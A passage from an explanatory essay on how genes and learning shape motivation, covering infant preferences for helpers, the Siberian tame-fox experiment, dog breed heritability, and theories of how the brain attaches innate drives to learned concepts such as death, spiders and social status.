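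Woo and colleagues also point out that meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, still find an overall preference for helpful characters. Such estimates can be too high if researchers are less likely to publish negative results. The researchers behind the new experiment preregistered it, setting out their methods and analyses in advance, which makes its main finding more credible. But the experiment measured looking, and an infant that looks more at a helper doesn't necessarily like it more.

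*Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) argues that infants may take helping as a sign that the helper cares about the individual it helps, not that it has a good character. Earlier experiments found that infants looked longer when an agent switched from helping to hindering the same individual. A change in either the agent's character or the relationship could explain their surprise. Woo and colleagues cite other experiments in which infants seem to expect an agent to treat new individuals as it treated earlier ones, which better fits an interest in character.

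Even a reliable preference at six or eleven months could be learned, because other people help infants many times every day. Alessandra Geraci and colleagues addressed this problem in 2025 by testing newborns about five days old. The newborns looked longer at animated scenes in which one shape helped another than at scenes in which one hindered another. They showed no such preference when the movements didn't look social. The finding needs independent replication, because newborns see poorly and might respond to some difference in movement that the control scenes didn't remove. The study also tested which events the newborns preferred to watch, not which character they liked.

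The evidence for an innate moral preference is therefore much weaker than the evidence for innate taste preferences, where reactions are visible in individual babies within hours of birth and don't require a forebrain. An infant could also learn to like helpers without an innate moral preference if it innately likes comfort and company and learns who provides them. The attraction to face-like patterns is well supported, although its exact trigger is uncertain.

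### What controls a newborn's behaviour

If Byrnes is right that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum start with no useful output, any useful behaviour that a newborn hasn't learned in the womb must come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem. Morton and Johnson argued similarly in 1991 that structures beneath the cortex control most of what newborns perceive and do. In 2023, Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph went further, arguing that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and that it gains this control slowly over the first year and beyond. In their view, developmental psychologists have often credited the infant cortex with behaviour that the brainstem produces.

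If the brainstem directs a newborn's gaze, a newborn that looks longer at one shape helping another is more likely to be responding to a simple feature of the movement than judging what the helper intends. The taste reactions of babies with anencephaly fit well with brainstem control, but they don't show that a normal newborn's cortex has no influence.

In 2019 Marco Buiatti and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of babies one to four days old and found a stronger response to upright face-like patterns than to upside-down ones. The response seemed to come from the cortex. But the cortex can respond to a pattern without controlling where the baby looks, and even a day-old baby may already have seen many faces.

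The preference for the mother's voice is harder to reconcile with a simple division of labour. Newborns have learned this voice, so Byrnes would expect the memory of it to be in the learning subsystem, yet that memory affects how they suck. The cortex might influence sucking without controlling the movements directly, or the memory might be stored elsewhere. Nobody has established which part of a human newborn's brain stores the memory.

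### How early preferences train the cortex

Leopold and Averbeck use the division of labour to explain how a baby's brain educates itself. They compare the hypothalamus to a tutor and the telencephalon, which includes the cortex and striatum, to its student. Innate drives and preferences determine much of what a newborn does. These actions expose the baby to milk, faces and voices, and the telencephalon learns from the experience. As it learns, it controls more of the baby's behaviour, until it can override those innate drives.

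Suckling keeps a newborn mammal alive and also teaches it to recognise its mother. In many species, an innate response to chemicals the mother releases helps the newborn find the nipple. While it feeds, it learns her individual smell and, in species with litters, the smells of its siblings. Leopold and Averbeck suggest that the hypothalamus motivates this kind of behaviour and also signals, through the dopamine system, when the behaviour has met a need. The behaviour alone would provide useful experience, so the hypothalamus could train the cortex without communicating with it, though the two are closely connected.

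The superior colliculus may direct babies' gaze toward faces early on, giving the cortex examples to learn from. The more often a baby looks at faces, the better its cortex can learn what an average face looks like and how each person's face differs from it. Babies would see faces even without an innate preference for them, because adults hold them, feed them and lean over them.

Leopold and Averbeck propose this as a theory but don't test it experimentally. Some support comes from children born with cataracts so dense that they could see no patterns until surgeons removed the cataracts when they were two to six months old. In 2001 Richard Le Grand and colleagues tested 14 of these patients, who had been able to see for at least nine years. The patients could tell faces apart by the shape of the eyes or mouth about as well as other people, but had difficulty when only the spacing between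 the features differed. The first months of vision therefore seem to matter for recognising faces, even though newborns see them only as a blur. But the cataracts hid everything else too, so the patients may have needed early experience of patterns in general rather than of faces.

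## Tame foxes and working dogs

Newborn babies are attracted to people, but nobody can breed humans to find out how far genes could strengthen or weaken that attraction. Breeders have done something similar with foxes and dogs. Breeding can evidently change what animals fear and enjoy within a few decades, but what it changes in their brains is much harder to determine.

### The Siberian fox experiment

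In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox, for tameness. Lyudmila Trut ran the experiment with him from the start and took over after his death. Belyaev suspected that selecting animals for behaviour alone would also produce the floppy ears and patchy coats of many domestic species. He started with 30 males and 100 females from Soviet fur farms. According to *Human Social Evolution*, most reacted to a gloved hand with fear, aggression or both, but a few seemed curious.

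In 1999 Trut described how the researchers scored the foxes. Once a month, starting when a pup was one month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. At seven or eight months, the researchers put the pup in one of three classes. Foxes in the lowest class fled or bit. Those in the middle class let people handle them but showed no friendliness, and those in the top class wagged their tails and whined. By the sixth generation, some foxes whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, so the researchers added an "elite" class for them.

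Trut usually bred no more than about 5% of the males and 20% of the females. Elite foxes made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70 to 80% by the late 1990s. The researchers did not train the foxes, and most lived in cages with only brief human contact. From about 1970 the institute also bred a line for aggression towards people, and it kept other foxes without selecting them for behaviour.

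*Selection for tameness modulates the expression of heme related genes* explains the advantage of comparing selected and unselected foxes rather than dogs and wolves. Dogs and wolves lead different lives, so some of the differences between them may come from experience, whereas the two groups of foxes lived in the same conditions.

### Pups with the wrong mother

Foxes in identical cages still have different mothers. A tame mother might teach her pups to be calm around people, and an aggressive one might expose hers to more stress hormones in the womb. Trut tested the first possibility by cross-fostering, giving newborn pups from one line to a mother from the other. She tested both by transferring embryos about a week old between pregnant females.

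After the transfer, a female could carry her own pups and another female's in the same litter. Trut had chosen the parents so that coat colour would show which pups were the female's own. The pups behaved like their genetic parents. By Trut's account, tame pups born to an aggressive mother ran to the cage door and wagged their tails when a person came, even though the mother growled at them. Aggressive pups born to a tame mother growled at people and retreated.

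In 2008 Frank Albert and colleagues reported a similar result for rats that Belyaev's institute had bred for tameness or aggression. Rats raised by mothers from the other line still behaved like the line they were born into. Similarly, deer mice raised by another species still care for their young the way their biological parents do.

These tests are strong evidence that the lines differ mainly because of their genes. The genetic mother could still have had some influence, because the transferred embryos had spent their first week in her womb. Tame foxes may also learn about people. If a pup is slightly less afraid of the hand that offers it food, it may take the food, learn that hands are pleasant, and come closer the next time. A more fearful pup runs away and never learns this. A small inherited difference in fear could grow through learning into a large difference in behaviour.

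### Searching for the genes

When researchers cross the tame and aggressive lines, the offspring are intermediate in behaviour on average. Breeding these hybrids further produces foxes with different mixtures of the two genomes, and researchers can then look for stretches of DNA that are associated with tameness. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* (Johnson, Wittgenstein and colleagues, 2015) confirmed some of the regions that earlier crosses had linked to behaviour.

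In 2018 Anna Kukekova and colleagues published the fox genome, along with DNA sequences from ten tame, ten aggressive and ten ordinary farm foxes. They found 103 regions where the populations differed unusually strongly. One of the most promising genes was *SorCS1*, which helps control receptors that neurons use to communicate. In *Identification of SORCS1 as a candidate gene associated with canine behavioral traits* (2026), Omi, Udagawa and colleagues propose that the same gene affects whether dogs succeed in guide-dog training. They followed up an earlier hint from only 28 dogs.

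Tameness evidently depends on more than one gene, but some of the 103 regions may have nothing to do with behaviour. Each line descends from a fairly small number of foxes, and in small populations a gene variant can become common by chance. Each gene's effect can also be small. *Selection for tameness modulates the expression of heme related genes* found only small differences in gene activity between the brains of selected and unselected foxes.

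### Foxes that were already friendly

In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) traced the experiment's foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the 1880s. Popular accounts often leave out this history and describe the experiment as turning wild foxes into something like dogs in ten generations. Wild foxes rarely bred in captivity, and the females often ate their young. Fur experts of the time associated docility with better breeding, although Lord and colleagues found no record of farmers deliberately selecting for friendliness.

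A Canadian promoter, photographed in 1922 holding a fox in his arms, supplied 65 pairs of foxes in 1928 to start a Russian fur industry. DNA passed down the maternal line in 24 of the experiment's foxes was all of Canadian origin. Belyaev had therefore selected among animals that already varied in tameness, which helps explain why they changed so quickly. When he tried a similar experiment with wild river otters, few of them bred and he gave up.

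Lord and colleagues also challenge the idea that selection for tameness produced the physical changes. Canadian farmers had deliberately bred foxes with white markings, and some of their foxes had floppy ears. Among the Siberian foxes, 12% of those selected for tameness had white patches and 9% had curled tails, compared with 1% of unselected foxes for each trait. Pups whose ears stayed floppy longer than usual were rare in both groups, at 0.23% of selected foxes and 0.17% of unselected ones. Lord and colleagues found no evidence that the tamest foxes were more likely to have any of these traits, which they should be if the same genes cause both tameness and the traits.

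Trut disputed the criticism, telling Science News that fewer than 10% of the fur-farm foxes were not very fearful or aggressive (*Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*). *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but argues that Lord and colleagues' criteria would exclude traits that most domestic animals share. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* instead attributes such traits to changes in how domestic animals reproduce.

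The history seriously weakens the claims that Belyaev repeated the domestication of the dog and that tameness brought floppy ears with it, but it weakens the evidence about motivation much less. The embryo transfers compared foxes with the same Canadian ancestry, so that ancestry can't explain why the lines differ. Friendly foxes were a small minority among the founders but the great majority forty years later. A few photographs can't show how common friendly foxes were in Canada. Lord and colleagues themselves accept that the behavioural differences are heritable and call the experiment a powerful study of behavioural genetics.

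### What a dog's breed predicts

People have bred dogs for particular jobs for much longer, yet Kathleen Morrill and colleagues found that breed explained only 9% of the behavioural differences between individual purebred dogs. For *Ancestry-inclusive dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes* (2022), they surveyed the owners of 18,385 dogs and analysed the DNA of 2,155. Breed explained little even though most behavioural traits had a heritability above 0.25.

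Many of the dogs were mongrels, which helped the researchers separate the effects of ancestry from those of owners' expectations. People who buy a border collie expect it to be obedient, and may train it more or describe it more generously. Owners are poor at guessing a mongrel's ancestry, so its ancestry has less influence on how they treat it. Mongrels with more border collie ancestry tended to respond better to commands, but Labrador ancestry had no clear effect on friendliness towards people, despite the breed's reputation.

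In TheScienceBreaker's *How mixed-breed dogs resolve the “horoscopes” surrounding dog breeds*, the researchers described strong evidence that genes contribute to retrieving, pointing and howling. They did not conclude that breeds have few or no inherited behaviours of their own, though *Natural Born Detourers* notes that many readers took the study as proof of this.

An earlier study seems to contradict the figure of 9%. MacLean, Snyder-Mackler and colleagues (2019), in *Highly heritable and functionally relevant breed differences in dog behaviour*, combined questionnaires about 14,020 dogs from 101 breeds with genetic data from other dogs of those breeds. Across 14 traits, "among-breed heritability" averaged 0.51. It was highest for trainability (0.73), aggression towards strangers (0.68) and chasing (0.62). These estimates were about five times as high as those from studies within a single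 breed.

Breeds can differ reliably on average even if the dogs within each breed vary greatly. Suppose the variance of chasing scores among all dogs is 100, of which 9 comes from differences between breeds and 91 from differences within them. Breed then explains 9% of the variation between individuals, so it is a poor guide to how one puppy will score. But if researchers average the scores of 100 dogs from each breed, most of the individual differences cancel out, leaving a variance of 91/100, or 0.91. True breed differences then account for 9/(9 + 0.91), or about 91%, of the variation between the averages.

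Averaging isn't the whole explanation, because MacLean and colleagues estimated heritability from the scores of individual dogs, sampling 25 from each breed at a time. They gave each dog the typical genetic profile of its breed and calculated how strongly similarity in behaviour went with similarity in DNA. Dogs of the same breed are only somewhat more alike genetically than dogs of different breeds. In a model of this kind, the share of individual variation that breed explains is roughly

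h²(w − b) / (1 − h²b)

where h² is the heritability, w is the genetic similarity of two dogs of the same breed, and b is that of two dogs of different breeds. If w were 0.75 and b were 0.65, a heritability of 0.5 would correspond to a share of only about 7%. These similarities are invented, but they show how a heritability of about 0.5 and a breed effect of about 9% could both be right.

MacLean and colleagues' figures could still include some effects of upbringing, since owners may treat related breeds similarly. The DNA and the questionnaire data also came from different dogs, so the study provides little evidence about individuals.

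Heritability can also differ greatly between populations. Alex, Gennotte and colleagues (2025), in *GWAS for behavioral traits in golden retrievers*, analysed more than 1,000 golden retrievers and found 12 places in the genome with a clear link to behaviour. They estimated the heritability of trainability at only about 0.05, compared with 0.73 in the study of many breeds, perhaps because golden retrievers differ little in the genes that affect it. Their estimate for fear of noises and unfamiliar objects was about 0.66, though with a wide margin of error.

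In *Domestic dog lineages reveal genetic drivers of behavioral diversification* (2022), Emily Dutrow and colleagues used DNA from more than 4,000 dogs and wild relatives and surveys of more than 46,000 dogs to identify ten major lineages of related breeds with different behavioural tendencies. The genetic variants that distinguish sheepdogs often lay near genes that guide growing nerve fibres to their targets. According to the US genome institute NHGRI, where Dutrow worked, many of the changes that define the lineages also occur in modern wolves. Like Belyaev, dog breeders seem to have worked largely with existing genetic variation.

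### Puppies before training

Adult dogs have had years to learn from people, so Emily Bray and colleagues tested 375 retriever puppies at about eight weeks old. The puppies came from an organisation that breeds service dogs, and still lived with their litters. A researcher hid food under one of two cups and pointed to that cup. The puppies chose the correct cup more often than chance. They did no better in later trials than in early ones, so they weren't learning the task during the test.

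The results, published in 2021, suggested that genetic differences accounted for more than 40% of the variation both in how well the puppies followed the gesture and in how long they looked at a person who was talking to them. But when they couldn't open a container of food, they rarely looked to a person for help. They seem to have been ready to respond to people before they had learned to ask for help.

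The experiment makes it unlikely that formal training produces this responsiveness, but eight weeks is long enough for puppies to learn something about human hands, especially if hands bring food. These puppies also came from parents chosen for working with people, so other dogs might do worse.

### What the breeders changed

Selection for tameness favours any change that makes a fox more willing to approach people, and reduced fear is the best supported of these changes. *Being a Dog* reports that foxes bred for tameness have much less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood, and that the adrenal glands that produce it are less reactive. This may also explain their longer breeding season, since chronic stress can prevent captive animals from breeding. In 2005 Brian Hare and colleagues found that tame fox pups followed human pointing about as well as puppies did, although nobody had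 selected them for it. Being less afraid may have left them freer to pay attention.

Young foxes and dogs form social attachments most easily during an early sensitive period, before they become wary of unfamiliar things. Trut reported that unselected pups began to show fear at about six weeks, but tame pups not until nine weeks or later. The genes could therefore make foxes friendlier by delaying fear, which would give them an extra three weeks to get used to people. The foxes would still learn their attachment to people, as a chick learns its attachment to its mother.

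Reduced fear alone may not explain how the elite foxes behaved. A fox that wasn't afraid should behave like those in the middle class, which tolerated handling without seeking it. The elite foxes whimpered for attention, which suggests that they found human contact rewarding. However, a pup with little fear could also learn to enjoy contact because people brought it food, and the breeding results can't distinguish this learning from a stronger innate tendency to find social contact rewarding.

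Some evidence points to such a reward in dogs. MacLean and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Bridgett vonHoldt and others, which linked dogs' sociability to changes in genes associated with Williams syndrome. People with the syndrome are often extremely friendly, even to strangers. The study compared only 18 dogs and 10 wolves, so its results need confirmation in larger samples.

Selection can also alter several tendencies at once. *The Genetic Architecture of Behavior in the German Shepherd Dog* (Marinescu, Svartberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 222 German shepherds from working lines with 132 from show lines. In a standard Swedish test, the working dogs were more curious, more sociable with strangers, keener to chase toys and, by the largest margin, more playful. They were not reliably more aggressive. A dog that loves to chase a toy is easy to reward, so a trainer can teach it to search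 for drugs or explosives.

The two lines may have grown up differently, which could explain part of the gap. The breeders could also have made chasing more rewarding, reduced the fear that interferes with play, or both, since bold dogs tended to score higher on all these traits.

### Herding

Herding looks more like a detailed innate goal. A young border collie may crouch, stare at the flock and circle to its far side the first time it sees sheep. But much of this behaviour resembles the way wolves watch, stalk, chase, bite and kill their prey, and Cosmos' *That dog herds ducks, kids, just about anything* describes herding as a restrained form of the same drive. Breeders seem to have strengthened the watching, stalking and chasing in border collies and weakened the biting.

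The biologists Raymond and Lorna Coppinger argued that dogs find these actions rewarding in themselves. This would explain why border collies will stalk ducks, children or moving cars, which they neither eat nor need to gather. It also means a shepherd can often reward a dog by letting it keep working.

A border collie could herd sheep without an innate picture of a gathered flock. In 2014 Daniel Strömbom and colleagues showed that a simulated dog could herd a large group of simulated sheep with two rules: if the sheep are scattered, go behind the furthest one and push it towards the rest, and if they are together, push the whole group towards the destination. The simulated dog moved from side to side, as real sheepdogs do. This doesn't prove that real dogs use these rules, but it shows that simple rules can produce orderly herding.

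The genetic evidence isn't yet precise enough to show what herding dogs inherit. In 2025 Hankyeol Jeong and colleagues compared the genomes of 12 herding breeds with those of 91 others. They found that working border collies had a distinctive version of *EPHB1*, a gene linked to spatial memory, and associated it with chasing and biting, according to Scimex's *Herding dogs' genetic pawprint*. But the study included only 15 border collies, and the gene's role needs testing in more dogs.

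*The Influence of Environmental and Genetic Factors and Training Background* describes watching, stalking and harmless chasing as products of selection, but concludes that herding dogs need suitable training to make full use of them. A collie has to learn when to stop, which whistle means left, and how close it can get before the sheep panic. Many collies readily bring sheep towards the shepherd but have more trouble learning to drive them away, because the dogs tend to run round to the far side of the sheep and bring them back.

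Dogs that guard sheep need almost the opposite motivation. Breeds such as the Maremma show little interest in stalking or chasing, and shepherds traditionally raise the puppies among sheep during the period when they form attachments. A puppy raised this way usually stays with the flock as an adult and treats the sheep as companions. Breeding has made this easier by weakening the urge to hunt, but the puppy still has to meet sheep at the right age to become attached to them.

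## How a genome can attach a drive to a learned concept

A guard dog can become attached to sheep because it can see, smell and touch them. People fear death and care about their standing with others, but neither has a particular look or smell, and people have to learn both concepts. If Byrnes is right about the cortex, nothing determines in advance which cells will represent them, so the genome can't simply specify a connection from the concept of death to the cells that produce fear.

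Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described this puzzle in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He found the desire for good-smelling food easy to explain, because a smell is a chemical and the genome only has to connect the cells that detect it with dopamine cells. But no sense organ detects social approval, and much of the brain has to work together to recognise it. Yet people reliably care about it, even those with serious emotional problems. Sutskever felt strongly that evolution had built this concern in but knew of no good hypothesis about how.

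He was also impressed by the speed, because he thought such desires had evolved fairly recently. The desire for status is probably older, because many other social animals, including hens, compete for rank. Reliability doesn't prove that the concern is innate. Everyone depends on other people's goodwill from birth, so nearly everyone could learn to value it, just as nearly everyone learns that water quenches thirst.

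Sutskever considered whether the genome might attach a drive to a learned concept by making activity at a particular location in the cortex rewarding, since most cortical areas lie in roughly the same place in everyone. He rejected the idea because people who lose half of their brain in childhood still develop the usual areas, all in the remaining half.

### Concepts the genome can't find

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that many human values and biases are "inaccessible to the genome". He started from a problem with artificial networks. Someone who wants an AI to value trees can't write a program in advance that will find the network's concept of a tree, because nobody knows where or how the network will store it. Turner thought the genome faces the same difficulty with the brain:

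1. A person learns the concept of death from experience.
2. Learning doesn't store the concept in a predictable place or form.
3. A hardwired circuit can respond to a thought only if it connects to the cells that represent it.
4. The genome therefore can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts about death and responds with fear.

The same argument applies to thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner, or whether someone has higher status. It doesn't apply to simple sights and smells, because the genome determines where signals from the sense organs enter the brain. A hardwired circuit could, for example, detect cute faces and release a reward. Turner concluded that the genome specifies fairly simple circuits and that complicated values develop from them through learning. The genome has room for a long list of drives, so the obstacle is finding the learned concept to attach a drive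 to.

The second step is the most open to challenge. Turner noted that people blind from birth use their cortex differently but still care about others, so caring about others can't depend on where a concept is stored. However, blindness may change the layout of the cortex less than he supposed. In 2020 N. Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues asked blind people to feel 3D-printed faces, and found responses in roughly the same area that responds when sighted people see faces.

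Even a connection to a fixed area of the cortex wouldn't be precise enough, because it couldn't distinguish between thoughts that use the same area. People may react very differently to hearing that one acquaintance finds them attractive than to hearing the same about another, even though both thoughts use much the same parts of the cortex. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes calls the difficulty of giving meaning to unlabelled learned concepts the "symbol grounding problem".

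Critics replied that the genome could pick out a concept using a few stored examples, without specifying where in the brain it would form. It might encode rough descriptions of ten trees and, once the brain had developed, connect a circuit to whichever cells responded most strongly to them. It could pick out death as something that follows severe illness, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves others unable to act. This description wouldn't have to define death exactly, so it could work both for people who believe in ghosts and for people who don't.

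Turner accepted that this was possible but thought it unlikely. He first guessed that the chance that the genome has access to such concepts was less than 4%, then raised it to about 8% after talking to another researcher and lowered it to 3% after reading about Lehrman's criticism of instinct theories. A better reply is that dreamless sleep and the inability to act are themselves abstract concepts, which the genome would have to find first. Defenders of Turner's argument also point out that adults often have to tell children that death is bad and isn't just a long sleep. That is weaker evidence, because an innate fear could mature late, as sexual desire does.

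### Values built up by reward

Fear of death may not need a drive of its own. Death prevents almost everything else a person wants, so anyone who understands it has reason to avoid it. This explanation fits shard theory, which Turner and Quintin Pope proposed in 2022. They suggest that a person's values consist of many "shards", which are learned influences on decisions. In their account, reward strengthens each shard in particular contexts, and the shard later becomes active in similar ones.

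In this theory, a baby that likes sweet juice could develop a shard that first makes it reach for juice in view and later leads it to walk to the kitchen or ask a parent for some. Other shards develop around playing with friends or pleasing a teacher, and when the child makes a decision, its shards can push toward the same choice or different ones. Concern for status could develop because approval often comes with food, comfort and company.

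Shard theory can explain why values depend on context. For example, someone may go to great trouble to help a crying child nearby but seldom think about children in similar distress far away. However, researchers have done little to test the theory as an account of the brain, and critics argue that it conflicts with the heritability of human attitudes. The theory also assumes that a few simple rewards are enough to produce social values, whereas Byrnes thinks the genome has to supply more specific social drives.

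### Training a predictor on an innate response

Byrnes agrees with Turner that the genome can't locate learned concepts in advance, but he thinks the brain can find them by learning what predicts its own innate responses. For example, a circuit in the brainstem might detect small, dark, scuttling shapes and respond by making a person flinch and raising their heart rate. *Two subsystems* places the amygdala in the learning subsystem. The amygdala receives signals from the cortex about what the person is seeing and thinking, along with a signal that the flinch has happened. It learns which of the cortical signals tend to come just before the flinch.

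The genome has to specify only the crude detector, the response, and the connections that carry the signals, not which cortical cells will represent spiders. In effect, the detector provides an example of the concept each time it fires, much as the critics suggested, but the examples come from experience instead of being inherited.

*The "short-term predictor"* illustrates this kind of learning with a golfer who often gets hit in the face just after someone shouts "Fore!" and eventually flinches at the shout. An innate circuit could make people flinch at a rapidly growing shape from birth, but it couldn't recognise a golf course or a low ceiling in a particular cave. The brain can use both the innate circuit and the learned predictor.

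Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who previously worked at Google DeepMind, supports Byrnes's proposal. In Asterisk, he recalls suggesting in 2016 that evolution built many specialised training signals into the brain. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, another interview by Patel, he says he would feel embarrassed if he imagined a famous AI researcher hearing him explain that researcher's theory badly. The genome couldn't have specified a response to podcasts, but a predictor could connect this imagined scene to an innate shame response.

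Marblestone proposes a separate predictor for each important innate response or sensation, such as flinching, laughing or tasting salt. A predictor for salt would help explain how Robinson and Berridge's rats remembered that a lever signaled salt even while they found salt repulsive.

### How the word "spider" could become frightening

A simple predictor adds up its inputs and compares the total with what happens:

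p = Σ wᵢxᵢ

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α(s − p)xᵢ

Here p is the prediction, xᵢ is the activity of input i, and wᵢ is the strength of its connection. The innate response s is 1 if the person flinches and 0 if not, and α is the learning rate. The rule resembles the one for reward-prediction error, but p predicts a particular response instead of reward in general.

Suppose a child has learned what spiders are but doesn't yet fear the word. Each time she sees one scuttle across the floor, the innate circuit makes her flinch. Two inputs to her amygdala are active, one for the sight of the moving spider and one for the concept of a spider. Both inputs have an activity of 1, their connections start at 0, and α is 0.2.

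| Encounter | Prediction | Error | Strength of each connection afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

Suppose also that a prediction above 0.4 triggers fear. Hearing the word "spider" activates the child's concept of a spider without her seeing one, so after three encounters the word produces a prediction of 0.39, which is just too weak. After the fourth, it produces 0.44, and the child feels a jolt of fear when someone says there is a spider behind her.

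Under the same rule, she should lose this fear quickly. If she hears the word and no innate response follows, the error is −0.44 and the connection weakens to 0.35. But Byrnes suggests that the prediction can trigger the response, which then confirms the prediction. He also suggests that the predictor learns little or nothing while a person is only imagining something. However, people often become less afraid of spiders after repeated, harmless contact with them, so a prediction can't confirm itself indefinitely.

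A reader of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* raised the opposite problem, that the child might come to fear everything present with the spider, including the person beside her and her own clothes. Byrnes replied that attention shifts around ten times a second and that the innate response makes the child attend mainly to the spider. Cortical signals about her clothes would then be weak or absent when the predictor learns.

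The rule also helps correct accidental connections. Suppose the child notices her green jumper at the first encounter, so its connection strengthens to 0.2. Each time she later notices the jumper and no spider appears, the connection loses a fifth of its strength. After ten such occasions, it is about 0.02.

Jacob Cannell, another AI researcher, has proposed a related mechanism called proxy matching. An innate circuit roughly matches some target early in life and helps the brain find a more precise learned representation of it, which then takes over from the circuit. Imprinting in chicks is one of his examples. But in Byrnes's account, the innate detector can keep training the predictor throughout life.

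Turner objected that imprinting starts with something a chick can see directly, and he couldn't think of a simple signal that reliably identifies being cheated, for instance. Byrnes's proposal has the same problem, because a predictor can't learn about cheating unless cheating sometimes triggers an innate response. Anger might be that response if being cheated usually means losing food or seeing a hostile face, but nobody has shown that people come to resent cheats this way.

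### Knowing about danger without fearing it

Experiments on people suggest that knowing what predicts danger is separate from responding to it with fear. In 1995 Antoine Bechara and colleagues repeatedly showed people a colour followed by a loud horn. A woman with damage to the amygdala on both sides could say which colour came before the horn, but her skin didn't show the usual sign of arousal when she saw it. A patient with damage to the hippocampus did show this skin response, but he couldn't say which colour had come before the horn.

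Words alone can also produce a fear response. In 2001 Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues told volunteers that they might receive a shock when a certain coloured square appeared. The square activated the left amygdala and made the volunteers sweat slightly more, though none received a shock. The volunteers already understood what a shock was, so the experiment doesn't show how they first learned to fear the idea.

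The woman with amygdala damage could still feel fear in response to a signal from her own body. In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues asked her and two other women with similar damage to inhale air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation, and all three panicked. The brain can evidently produce some innate fear without the amygdala, as Byrnes would expect.

Her reaction to animals fits his account less well. When Feinstein and colleagues took her to an exotic pet shop, she held a snake and repeatedly tried to touch more dangerous animals, including a tarantula. If an innate detector in her brainstem could trigger fear by itself, she should have been more afraid. The detector may depend on the amygdala, or it may mainly direct attention, and evidence from one patient can't establish which.

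### Snakes, flowers and poisoned water

In 1989 Michael Cook and Susan Mineka tested whether monkeys learn to fear some things more easily than others. They showed laboratory-reared rhesus monkeys films of a frightened monkey, edited so the monkey seemed to be reacting to a toy snake, a toy crocodile, artificial flowers or a toy rabbit. After 12 viewing sessions, the monkeys had learned to fear snakes and crocodiles but not flowers or rabbits. In a later experiment, monkeys used the filmed flowers as a signal for food as readily as they used the snakes, so they could see the flowers well enough to learn about them.

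Seeing another monkey's fear presumably triggered some fear in the viewers. A predictor with the same learning rate for everything would have connected that fear to the flowers as readily as to the snakes. The genome must therefore influence what the predictor learns, perhaps by drawing attention to snake-like shapes or by making connections from those shapes change faster. If the learning rate were 0.3 for snakes and 0.01 for flowers, 12 pairings would produce predictions of about 0.99 for snakes and 0.11 for flowers.

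In 2013, Quan Van Le and colleagues found a possible source for this bias. They recorded from the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that receives signals from the superior colliculus, in macaques that had probably never seen a snake. Some cells there responded more strongly and quickly to snakes than to faces or hands. But Cook and Mineka's monkeys needed to see another monkey's fear before they became afraid, so detecting a snake doesn't seem to produce strong fear by itself. The evidence from both the monkeys and the patient fits a detector that guides learning better than one that causes fear directly.

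Human babies may have a similar bias. In 2009 Judy DeLoache and Vanessa LoBue found that babies looked longer at films of snakes when they heard a frightened voice than when they heard a happy one. The voice made no such difference with films of other animals. The babies showed no sign of fear.

Rats learn selectively about poison. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats sweetened water, with each lick producing a flash and a click. They then made some of the rats ill with X-rays or a toxin and gave others an electric shock. The ill rats later avoided the sweet taste but not the light and sound, while the shocked rats did the opposite. Since one group learned about the taste and the other about the light and sound, the rats could evidently detect both kinds of cue.

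In 1982 Glenda Gemberling and Michael Domjan found a similar bias in rats one day old, which learned to avoid a taste after illness and a texture after a shock. Rats that young have had little time to learn the bias from experience, such as becoming ill from spoiled food. The genome seems to give the predictor for nausea strong connections from taste, and the predictor for pain strong connections from touch, sight and sound. This is the guided learning rule suggested earlier for flavours and curtains.

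A predictor that looks only a fraction of a second ahead can't fully explain taste aversion, because rats can learn to avoid a flavour even if they become ill several hours later. In *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, Byrnes proposes that the brain can extend its predictions by feeding a short-term predictor's output back into a loop. His example is predicting a meal within the next ten minutes. For a gap of several hours, the brain may need to store the taste in some special way until the illness begins.

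### From spiders to sympathy and status

Sympathy poses another problem, because nobody can directly sense another person's feelings. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes that the brainstem has innate detectors for human faces, voices and movements. An active detector directs attention to the other person and briefly away from one's own body. The cortex then represents how the other person seems to feel, and predictors that learned from one's own pleasure and pain respond to this representation. Because the detector is active, the hypothalamus treats the predictors' output as information about someone else.

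Byrnes thinks the resulting reward depends on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and on how important the encounter feels. A simplified version is

r = f × a × q

where f runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, a is the level of arousal, and q is how pleased or displeased the other person seems. If a friend is delighted by a gift, with q at 0.8 and a at 0.5, the giver gets a reward of 0.4. The same delight in an enemy gives a reward of −0.4, while an enemy's disappointment is rewarding. One circuit could therefore produce both compassion and spite.

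The same mechanism could also make people want admiration. The detectors respond especially strongly when someone makes eye contact or turns to speak, and at those moments that person is usually thinking about whoever they are facing. An employee whose boss smiles at them is therefore likely to experience the boss's pleasure as approval, and high arousal makes the reward larger. Predictors could then extend the reward to praise in an email or the thought of a future promotion. The genome wouldn't have to encode the concept of status. Disapproval would be unpleasant for the same reason, although Marblestone also assumes an innate shame response.

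This would solve Sutskever's puzzle if the brain works this way, but most of the social part is conjecture. Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and predictors, fairly confident about how attention separates one's own feelings from other people's, and much less confident about the circuit for compassion and spite. He offered the earlier examples in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* as illustrations, not complete descriptions. Marblestone also calls the proposal very speculative.

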